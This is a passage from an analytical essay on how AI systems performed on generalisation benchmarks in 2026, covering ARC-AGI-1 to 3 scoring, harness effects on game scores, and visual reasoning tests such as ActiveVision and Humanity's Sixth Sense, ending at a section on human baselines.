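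Fitting a capable model into those limits takes a lot of engineering. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, report 189 runs on the semi-private tasks under competition conditions. Their best score, 56.67%, came from an open reasoning model that uses only a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts", for each word. They removed the less useful experts to save memory and gave the model a tool for checking programs.

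With a smaller reasoning model, they raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of that gain came from how they ran the model, for instance by giving every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second. The foundation had measured 42.4% for the same model without their fine-tuning or a time limit. A low score under competition limits can therefore partly reflect a shortage of computing time.

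### How little generality a high score can require

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 in September 2026. The preview of o3 had reached the same percentage in its cheaper setting, although on the semi-private tasks. But the small model can't do anything else, because its vocabulary consists only of the ten colours and four punctuation marks for laying out grids. Its developers trained it from scratch on ARC data, including the example pairs of the evaluation tasks but not the test answers. Training and testing took a little over four hours in total on one processor.

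The model still had to apply each rule to an input whose answer it had not seen, so it was generalising in the narrow sense. But its developers had supplied much of what it needed. They gave every cell its coordinates, and they trained the model on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles because they knew the rules would still hold after those changes. Chollet's distinction between what is new to a system and what is new to its developers applies awkwardly here, because the developers didn't know the rules of the hidden puzzles but knew very well what kind of puzzle to expect.

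Practice on artificial puzzles can narrow the gap further. NVARC, the 2025 winner, trained its model on 3.26 million samples, which it made largely by generating new puzzles and altering copies of them. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that a developer could take this much further with a reasoning model: have it invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Almost any hidden puzzle would then resemble one from training, and the model would hardly need to adapt to it. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. (The signs that models had seen ARC data belong to the later section on leaked questions.)

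More artificial puzzles do not always help, however. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 different rules and rejected any that a set of twelve simple shortcut programs could solve. They trained NVARC further on these puzzles, but no version did better than one trained further on 1,920 real tasks instead. This is only weak evidence against the foundation's argument, because NVARC's model had already seen millions of artificial samples. The new puzzles were also unlike real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in about 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Practice may well help most when it closely resembles the test, which is what worries the foundation.

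CompressARC is a better counterexample because it trains a new network, with random initial settings, on each puzzle alone, so the network can't have learned from similar ones. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with 76,000 parameters. Its designers still chose a network structure that suits grids, but at least a fifth of those tasks can evidently be solved without training on a large stock of earlier puzzles.

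### The reply from general models

However, some systems with high scores are general models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 passed 90% without anyone building a separate puzzle solver for them, and they also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI said that the largest version of GPT-5.6 had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller version by itself.

The change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 also affected the two kinds of system differently. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Cognizant's approach dropped from about 76% to about 17%. If general models had succeeded only by the small model's methods, one would expect their scores to drop much more. In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that scores fell by a factor of two to three across all the main methods, and concluded that AI systems had a fundamental difficulty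 with combining rules. Opus 5's scores, which came a few months later, make that conclusion look too strong.

I find this reply convincing but limited. A purpose-built solver shows that a high score is possible without generality, but it doesn't show how a different system got the same score. A broadly capable model may still have gained its last thirty points on ARC-AGI-2 from practice on millions of similar puzzles. When GPT-5.6 passed 90% on that set, it scored only 7.8% on the foundation's newer interactive games, although later models have done far better.

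Beger and colleagues tested whether five models from early 2026, mostly at low reasoning settings, could use the rule behind each public training task in ARC-AGI-1 in several ways. Besides solving the usual test, each model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new input-output pairs followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models produced the correct grid for 63 to 89% of tasks, but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58%.

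Part of that drop is expected, because anyone who sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to make at least one across five tests than in a single test. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tests between 74 and 85% of the time. If its failures had been unrelated, it would have passed all five on 34% of tasks, but it passed all five on 47%.

The contradictions are more informative. When a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got one of the other questions wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time, so it usually wasn't applying the rule it had written down. However, the model got each question in a fresh conversation, so it could not consult the program. Beger and colleagues also gave no score for people on the five tests, and people contradict themselves too.

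They then made 50 new puzzles by hand, which they judged harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. The models now produced the correct grid only 17 to 64% of the time, and passed all five extra tests on 1 to 8% of the puzzles. This drop could come from greater difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The ARC Prize Foundation now thinks that private tasks should be out-of-distribution with respect to any public examples in order to test generalisation properly. This conflicts with one of the original aims of ARC-AGI-2, whose designers matched the public and hidden evaluation tasks in difficulty so that a score on one set would predict the score on the other. That predictability also makes the hidden set easier to prepare for.

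## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games that come without rules or a stated goal. A grid puzzle gives the solver all its examples at the start, but in these games the player can only learn how a game works by making moves and watching what happens. Leading models scored below 1% when the test came out. By November one model had reached 100%, but it scored 70.3% with different software around it.

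### What the player sees

The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Players control each game with some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on any cell. Apart from short animations showing the result of a move, nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels require the player to combine what earlier ones taught.

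The instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation published for models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains only how to reply. A model answers with the name of an action, such as ACTION3, and adds coordinates from 0 to 63 if the action is a click, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent*.

The designers also left out the hints that ordinary video games provide. There are no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The games' public names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might reveal the goal. To keep the games distinct, the designers compared the lengths of programs that solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

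The public game cd82 shows how much a player has to work out. It has a container, some paint and, at the top left, a target pattern. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the solution, which is to turn the container the right way and then dip it to recreate the pattern. A new player knows none of this. Pressing ACTION3 turns the container and ACTION5 applies paint, but neither result shows what the paint is for. The player has to notice that the container's direction determines which side changes, and to guess that the pattern in the corner is a target and not a decoration. The player can plan a series of turns and dips only after working this out. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

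Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, to avoid the predictability of ARC-AGI-2.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how far a player gets and how many actions it takes. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The measure is therefore close to the experience term in Chollet's formula.

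For each level that the AI completes, let $h$ be the human baseline, which is the number of actions that a typical successful first-time player took, and let $a$ be the AI's number. The score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. These examples come from ARC Prize's documentation, but the last could hardly occur in an official test under the policy announced at launch. To limit costs, the foundation said it would stop a model at five times the human number of actions, here 50, and the level would then count as unfinished.

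The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so an AI that completes only the first four levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. Early levels count for less partly because an AI can pass them by luck. On the first level of the public game ls20, random moves succeed once in 355 attempts.

ARC Prize changed two parts of the rule on 14 April 2026. The baseline changed from the second-best human player on each level to the median player among those who completed the level. Suppose four people finish a level in 10, 12, 15 and 20 actions. The old baseline is 12 and the new one is 15, because with an even number of players ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two. An AI that needs 20 actions would have scored 36% before the change and 56% after it. ARC Prize changed the baseline because, in at least one game,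 an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach.

The other change raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not lower the score of an otherwise excellent game. Suppose an AI easily beats the baseline on four levels out of five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2. Under the old rule it would have scored 90%. Under the new one its weighted average is 103%, which counts as 100% for the game. ARC Prize says a total of 100% means the AI matched the median player on every level, but that is not quite right, because the higher cap lets an AI fall short on one level and still score 100%.

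These changes matter little for comparisons over time. ARC Prize estimates that they added about half a percentage point to scores. That is a lot for a model at 0.3%, but models tested in May under the new rule still scored below 1%, so the rule can't account for the later rise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no further change to the scoring, but it does list new versions of 15 public games on the same day, which makes earlier results on those games harder to compare with later ones.

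The online critic momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that the metric guarantees high scores for people and heavily marks down anything below them. The first objection is fair, since the people who set the baseline score 100% by definition, though how many people can finish the games is a separate question. The second explains little of the original gap between people and models. With a cut-off at five times the baseline, squaring can lower the score for a completed level by a factor of five at most. The best model in March scored 0.37%, so it would have scored about 2% at most without squaring.

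### The scores from March to December

Official results now come from two harnesses, which differ in what information a model retains between moves. In the *Standard harness*, the model retains only the notes it selects. The *Provider Adapter* uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize reports the two sets of results separately. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

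| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
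| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Karten (2026) reports in *Continual Harness* that the June figure was the best verified score at the end of that month. The record in the Standard harness therefore rose from 1.5% to 62.7% in a little over two months. The Standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal's account of the foundation's results of 4 December. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't name the harness for each score. It was presumably achieved with the Provider Adapter, since Fable's Standard score was 81.2%.

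Not every recent model does well on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness may explain part of this gap, but a high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee one on ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation also ran a public competition that used the private games. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. The company had also won a small trial contest in August 2025, scoring 12.58% with a network that learnt to predict which actions would change the screen. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release for the runner-up, reports 4,923 teams and a 1.40-point gap between first and second place. Competitors built their systems for this test, so their scores also reflect what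 they knew about it.

### How the early models went wrong

A recorded game shows the player's moves and often its stated reasons, which a score does not. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of games played by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so the analysis relied on separate runs in which it was asked to explain itself. Those explanations may not match how it played in the scored runs.

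The most common error was seeing what a move did without working out how it could help. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that ACTION3 turned the container, and by its sixth that ACTION5 applied paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero. In another game, cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape but then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal.

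The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of sand, or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading one colour across a board. It took ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. In each case, the model guessed a whole set of rules from a resemblance on the screen and wasted actions testing them.

A model could clear a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 misinterpreted a click as teleporting the active character, but still cleared the first level in 37 actions. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but by then its mistake had become a rule that every target needed a click, and it got no further. The wrong theory was a shortcut, like the length rule for the club words. The run scored 2.04% for the game, because the first of the seven levels can contribute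 at most 3.6%. The game was also hard for people, and only three of the ten who tried it finished.

The two models scored almost the same but had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses, often including the right one, but failed to commit to any. In the game ar25, for example, it identified that objects moved as mirror images of each other but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

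### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra was writing notes that looked more like algebra than a story about the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from s5i5, a public game with coloured mechanisms that can grow, shrink and turn. One note, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, lists operations and the cell to click for each. Another, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, is a plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10, with the steps in the order they have to happen.

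Notes like these avoid two of the earlier problems, because they connect each action to its effect and to a plan, and they contain no borrowed theory about bats or falling blocks. They are also easy to check, because a wrong coordinate or length will conflict with the next screen. But this is an observation from recordings, not an experiment, so Astra may have written good notes because it understood the games, and might have done well with clumsier ones.

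With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, because it thought machines would need far more exploration. Systems that search by brute force still do, but leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

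By the test's measure, Astra learnt these games from less experience than a typical successful player. But the measure starts at the first move, so it excludes earlier practice. Whether developers had trained models on similar games is covered in the later section on training aimed at tests. The measure also excludes the amount of thinking before each action. Astra could compare any number of plans before it acted, and its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each one completed.

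In a separate trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program to navigate the maze, added others for combat and for the patrols, and wrote one more to check its predictions against what had happened. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

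### What a model remembers between moves

Astra's two main scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model on the same set of games. They can differ so much because a language model doesn't automatically retain its previous move. For each move, the harness sends a new request, and the model can use only what that request contains and what it learned in training.

Suppose a model playing cd82 works out in its private reasoning that the container must face left before the next dip, then replies "ACTION3". If the harness saves the reply but discards the reasoning, the model will see on its next turn that it pressed ACTION3, but not why. The model can preserve its plan by writing it in the reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At launch, the instructions told models that their entire reply would be available on the next turn.

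The foundation chose such a bare arrangement because of tests it ran before the launch. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. One, from Duke University, let a model run code to search its record of past moves. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35.

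The ARC Prize Foundation presents this as evidence that success on games a harness was built for does not carry over to unseen ones. The example supports this only indirectly, since neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the researchers were given. But it shows that a harness can greatly change the result on one game and have no effect on another. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen well enough to play, so its score of zero on tr87 had some other cause.

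Results on the public games confirm that a purpose-built harness can raise scores greatly. On 19 July, when the official record was still 7.8%, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had scored 99.9% on those games. Another entry, which scored 99.0%, wrote a program that modelled each game and ran it to plan its moves. Developers report these scores themselves and can study the public games beforehand. The foundation has published a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

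OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that the official harness put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage by discarding its private reasoning after each move and cutting off the oldest part of the game when the record became too long. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available and summarises long conversations so that the model can continue, and its products work the same way.

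With both features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, ahead of Opus 5's official 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's official score was 7.8%. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be almost fivefold, but OpenAI refers to a tripling in its title, so it may have measured its own "before" score on a different set of games.

Chollet accepted much of the argument. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that companies would then be tested under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. The foundation had already predicted in its launch paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of the services that companies sell.

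When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways. These are some of the results for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

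With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. A model that does no private reasoning has none to preserve, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% in the bottom row probably came mostly from a better record of the game so far. ARC Prize did not report the effect of each of the adapter's features separately.

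Astra also used 49% less text with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast, counting only the combinations of game and reasoning setting that it solved in both harnesses. With the adapter, Astra keeps its earlier work, so it has less to work out again.

The case for the Standard harness is that it gives every company's model the same interface and all the information needed to win. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This argument has some force, because a sensible person who expected to forget everything except their notes would take very good notes. The Standard harness is also the right basis for comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web points out that the often-repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, and that on the Standard harness the scores are 62.7%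 and 7.8%.

The argument for the Provider Adapter is that it tests a model under the conditions its developer trained it for, using features available to any programmer. It is also closer to the human tests, since the players could remember what they had thought on earlier moves. So 99.9% seems the fairer of Astra's two scores for judging whether AI systems learn new games as well as people do. The Standard result is still useful as a narrower measure of how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

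The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% in the Standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, but when both have their developers' memory features, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%.

### Closed games with fixed goals

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not regard it as proof of AGI. It noted that the games have a narrow format and that their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. *Deterministic* means that the same move in the same situation always has the same result. One clear observation can therefore establish a rule, and a player that knows the rules can test a long plan in advance without chance upsetting it. Astra's programs for the maze in tu93 depended on this.

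Each game also has a winning condition that its designer fixed in advance, so the player has to discover the goal but not choose it. Nothing changes while the player is thinking. In contrast, someone who takes over a school timetable has to decide what would make it better, while teachers fall ill and parents ask for changes.

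## Visual tasks that people still do better

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A month later, researchers reported its results on questions about ordinary photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. It answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. Other visual tests from 2026 showed similar gaps, although some have narrowed quickly.

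### Following a rope through a tangle

ActiveVision, released in July 2026, has 85 questions of 17 kinds. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (*An Exam for Active Observers*, 2026) designed it to require *active observation*, which means looking at an image repeatedly because each look determines where to look next.

One task shows a tangled rope with labelled points along it. The solver starts at a green "S", follows the rope to its far end and lists the points in the order they come. The solver can read the labels at a glance, but putting them in order requires looking closely at each crossing to see which strand continues the rope, then moving on to the next crossing without losing the place.

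Another task shows an irregular shape on a paper template and a cloth covered with fabric patches. The solver has to count the patches whose outline exactly matches the template. A computer generates the outlines at random, so they have no names like "triangle" or "star". A description such as "a blob with a bulge on the left" may fit several patches, so the only safe method is to compare each one with the template.

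A program makes each question by drawing an exact figure and recording the answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photograph, for instance by making curves into ropes. The generator could have altered a crossing and made the recorded answer wrong, but this can't have happened often, because three people who answered all the questions averaged 96.1%.

The best model without tools, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 questions right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these scores do not show how the newest systems would do.

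One wrong label makes a whole list wrong, so someone who got each step right 90% of the time would get only 43% of eight-step lists right. But this strict scoring does not explain the models' results. On three tasks that involve following a path, most attempts went wrong within the first step or two, and none was completely right.

The models also undercounted, and fell further behind as the number of objects grew. When asked which parts of two panels differed, they usually answered that none did. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences, and it missed all of them at its three highest reasoning settings.

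### Seeing what a picture implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer things that a scene doesn't show directly, whereas ActiveVision shows the solver everything it needs. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI and the start-up Elorian, has 288 questions about images and 234 about videos. One question asks why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Another shows an upside-down robot and asks what would have to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, answered that the robot needed power and a program for its motors, but the expected answer was that somebody had to turn it over.

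Models answer in their own words. Another model, Claude Opus 5, compares each answer with a list of required facts written by people, without seeing the picture. An answer is marked correct only if it contains every fact on the list. When Guo and colleagues had models from two other companies also grade a sample, the graders agreed on more than 95% of answers.

Because the answers are free-form, there is no fixed score for guessing. To estimate what guessing would score, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without the pictures, and it scored 6.6%. It answered only 4 of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts. Most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower had passed in front of a boat or behind it.

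Twenty people produced the human score of 93.1%. Reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions and required unanimous agreement on the answers. This selection is reasonable for a test of what people find obvious, but people would score lower on unselected questions about the same pictures.

The leading models scored about the same. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4% in October, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so its small lead over GPT-6 Astra may be due to chance. Earlier models did much worse, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.5%, Opus 5 at 30.5% and Opus 5.5 at 44.6%.

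Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of failures on the Humanity's Sixth Sense benchmark to perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction someone was facing. Another 41% were failures to infer something the picture only implied, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% were errors of reasoning from correctly understood facts. A Russian news report, iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал*, wrongly combined the first two categories and attributed 94% of all errors to machine vision. It also wrongly called GPT-6 Astra's score only slightly better than chance, when the score without pictures was 6.6%.

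Even this division is uncertain, because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. In the robot example, the model may not have noticed that the robot was upside down, or it may have noticed and failed to see why that mattered. The reply is the same in either case. Guo and colleagues also report that when several models failed a question, most of them typically failed for the same reason. The labelling may partly explain this, since Opus 5 read the same question and reference answer each time.

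### How fast the scores have moved

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tests basic visual skills with 388 questions on subjects such as mazes, shadows, folded paper and stacked blocks, based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

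Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children at one school. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. With so few questions and only one school, these comparisons are rough.

By June 2026, Seed 2.1 Pro had reached 73.7%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. The gap between the best model and the adults had fallen from 44 points to 20 in about five months. That month, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 had failed, but it still rated their geometric reasoning at the level of young children.

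Scores have risen even more on a more practical test. The research group Epoch AI deliberately misassembled three pieces of IKEA furniture and took 60 photographs at different stages. Models received the official instructions, a tool for enlarging the photographs and a way to run code, and had to find any mistake. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Astra scored 80% in September, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of November 2025. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI often found no mistake, much as the models in ActiveVision tended to answer that nothing had changed, while Google's Gemini models almost always assumed that there was a mistake.

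### Letting models crop images and write code

The main scores on ActiveVision and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* come from models that received each image or video once and had no tools. Both teams also ran models as coding agents, which could crop and enlarge images and write programs to analyse them. Guo and colleagues did this for 388 of their questions. The table compares the same models with and without tools.

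| Test | Model | Without tools | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| ActiveVision | Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% |

The best agent on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* used GPT-6 Astra and scored 59.3%, still far below the human score.

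On ActiveVision, the agents did best at comparing shapes, because a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. They did worse at following paths, where Claude Fable 5 got 10 of 25 questions right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 3 and GPT-5.5 got 1. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question, while people took about half a minute and used no tools.

One failure shows how an agent can reason correctly from a misread picture. GPT-5.5 had to count the enclosed regions in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network whose strands don't cross, Euler's formula gives

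$$\text{regions} = \text{strands} - \text{beads} + 1.$$

The network had 77 strands and 68 beads, and therefore 10 regions. The agent's program missed some of them among the cracks between the stones and found only 67 strands and 56 beads, so the formula gave 12 regions. The agent had chosen a good method and done the arithmetic correctly, but it did not notice that a dozen beads were missing from its annotated image.

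On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the agents made fewer errors of most kinds. They overlooked the decisive clue 110 times, down from 154. But they mistook objects that overlap in a picture for objects that are lined up in space about as often as before, 101 times compared with 102. One question asks whether the "T" of a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered that it would, because the two were aligned in the photograph. Enlarging the photograph does not help much with this kind of question, because the enlarged version is also flat.

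Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, gave models tools for enlarging images and running code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only 60% to Sol's 59%, which suggests that more inspection isn't always better.

### Three possible causes

Researchers often explain these failures by the way a model processes an image. The model converts the image into a limited number of *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small part of the image. If the tokens leave out a fine detail, later reasoning can't recover it. Enlarging part of the image should help, because the enlarged part gets its own tokens. The drop in overlooked clues fits this explanation. The depth errors fit it less well, because they persisted however closely the agents looked.

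A limited set of tokens doesn't rule out active observation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can shift its attention among the tokens while it reasons, in effect looking again at what it has already received. However, it can't find information that the tokens don't contain.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the fact that models reason mainly in words. In one BabyVision puzzle, three winding lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described a line as curving down and forming the outermost path on the left, then switched to another line at a crossing and reached the wrong bin. A person would follow the line by eye or with a finger. Describing the line in words works poorly because a short description can fit several curves.

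If words are the main obstacle, models that can draw their answers should do better. Chen and colleagues turned 280 of the questions into drawing tasks and gave them to three image generators. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of the models that answered in words, because both the systems and the scoring were different. Still, the result suggests that being able to draw is not enough to enable a system to follow a line.

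Models may also have had too little relevant practice. People seldom write down what any reader can see. The caption of a street photograph may name the town and the year, but it is unlikely to mention that the stop sign stands some way in front of the shop. A model that learns about images largely from such text would know much more about famous buildings than about which objects are in front of others. If lack of practice is the problem, scores should rise quickly once developers add suitable examples. The recent gains are consistent with this, but a better way of turning images into tokens could also explain them.

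All three explanations predict that longer reasoning will help only a little, so its small effect can't show which is correct. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5's score rose only from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at the highest setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much. With no reasoning, it did no better than when it received the question without the image. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text in *Humanity's First Exam*, where visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers.

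The results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are more mixed. Guo and colleagues published results for eleven kinds of question at different reasoning settings. When these are weighted by the number of questions of each kind, GPT-6 Astra's score rises from about 40% at the medium setting to about 50% at the highest. Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about two points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra's tokens must therefore have contained some useful information that it did not use when it reasoned more briefly. This is evidence against lost detail being the whole explanation, at least for this model.

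Better models have raised scores more than longer reasoning has. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher than Opus 5 with about half as much written reasoning per question. The small effect of extra reasoning therefore doesn't mean that progress on these tasks has stopped.

### Poor eyesight or poor generalisation?

A model may fail a visual question because it didn't get the facts from the picture, or because it got them but couldn't apply them to an unfamiliar case. Only the second is a failure of reasoning about something new.

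One way to test whether a failure comes from visual perception is to give the model the facts in words. This would be easy with ActiveVision, because a program drew every figure and the exact course of every rope is known. A researcher could give a model the list of coordinates instead of the image and ask for the labels in order. If the model succeeded, the original failure would have come from misreading the image. The bead network comes close to this experiment, since the agent's method would have given the right answer with the right counts.

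In the robot example, it would be enough to ask separately which way up the robot is. A model that answered correctly but still recommended a new program would have detected the clue without recognising its importance. Paired questions like these could measure how often this happens, which Guo and colleagues' labels can't do.

However, visual skills can themselves generalise well or badly. People can compare two outlines they have never seen, and they can follow a garden hose as easily as a rope. To test this in a model, a researcher could train it on pictures of ropes until it followed them reliably, then test it on hoses, rivers and tangled cables. If it could follow all of them, its earlier failures were probably due to too little training. If it could follow only ropes, it would have learnt something narrower than people do, even if its score on the original test was perfect.

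## How the human score is obtained

Tests of generalisation usually report a human score next to the models' scores, and for the ARC tests it is often 100%. In ARC-AGI-2, this means that each task was solved by at least one person. In ARC-AGI-3, the testers picked a reference player and defined that player's result as 100%. Readers can easily misread either figure as meaning that the average person solved every task.

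### One panel, two human scores

Suppose ten people try the same ten puzzles. The number who solve each puzzle, from the easiest to the hardest, is

10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2.

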